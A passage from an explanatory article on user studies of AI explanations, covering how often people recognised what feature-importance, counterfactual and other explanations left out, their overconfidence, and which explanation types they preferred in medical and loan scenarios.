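| Importance of each measurement for the whole model | 68% | Below 39% |
| Smallest change that would alter the prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | Below 39% |

Random guessing among the three answers would be correct 33% of the time. People who understood what an explanation showed were not significantly better at recognizing what it left out.

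For the importance scores and the model itself, people who wrongly drew a conclusion from missing information were significantly more confident than those who correctly said they couldn't tell. The difference wasn't significant for the other two kinds of explanation.

None of these explanations highlighted text, but marking a single insult could lead readers to make the same kind of mistake about the rest of the comment. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating the limits of an explanation or adding a complementary one. A platform could add a note next to the marked insult: "This passage was enough for removal. Other passages may also break the rules." The experiment didn't test whether such warnings work, and Spillner and colleagues' hidden instruction suggests that many people wouldn't read them.

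### Feeling well informed

People's ratings of how easy an explanation is to understand can't replace a test of their understanding. Xuan and colleagues' participants rated the two-measurement chart and the importance scores easiest to understand. They also understood the content of these explanations best, but they were significantly worse at recognizing what these explanations left out than what the smallest-change explanations left out.

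Ratings are still useful for finding out what people want. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants rated explanations of AI decisions in several imagined situations. Some explanations were complete, while others gave only selected information. For example, a contrastive explanation compared the case with one that had a different outcome, and a counterfactual explanation described what would have changed the decision.

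Complete explanations got the highest ratings overall, but this depended on the scenario. In a medical scenario, people rated a comparison with a different patient about as highly as the complete explanation. When the AI had denied a loan, people liked the complete explanation less than in the other scenarios. They most liked a contrastive explanation and a counterfactual one that told the applicant what employment and income would have led to approval.

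An applicant may reasonably care more about how to get the next loan than about everything that counted against the last application. But the participants rated these explanations without having to act on them, so a lender can't learn from the ratings whether applicants who get the shorter explanation would find an error in their records or correctly work out what to change.
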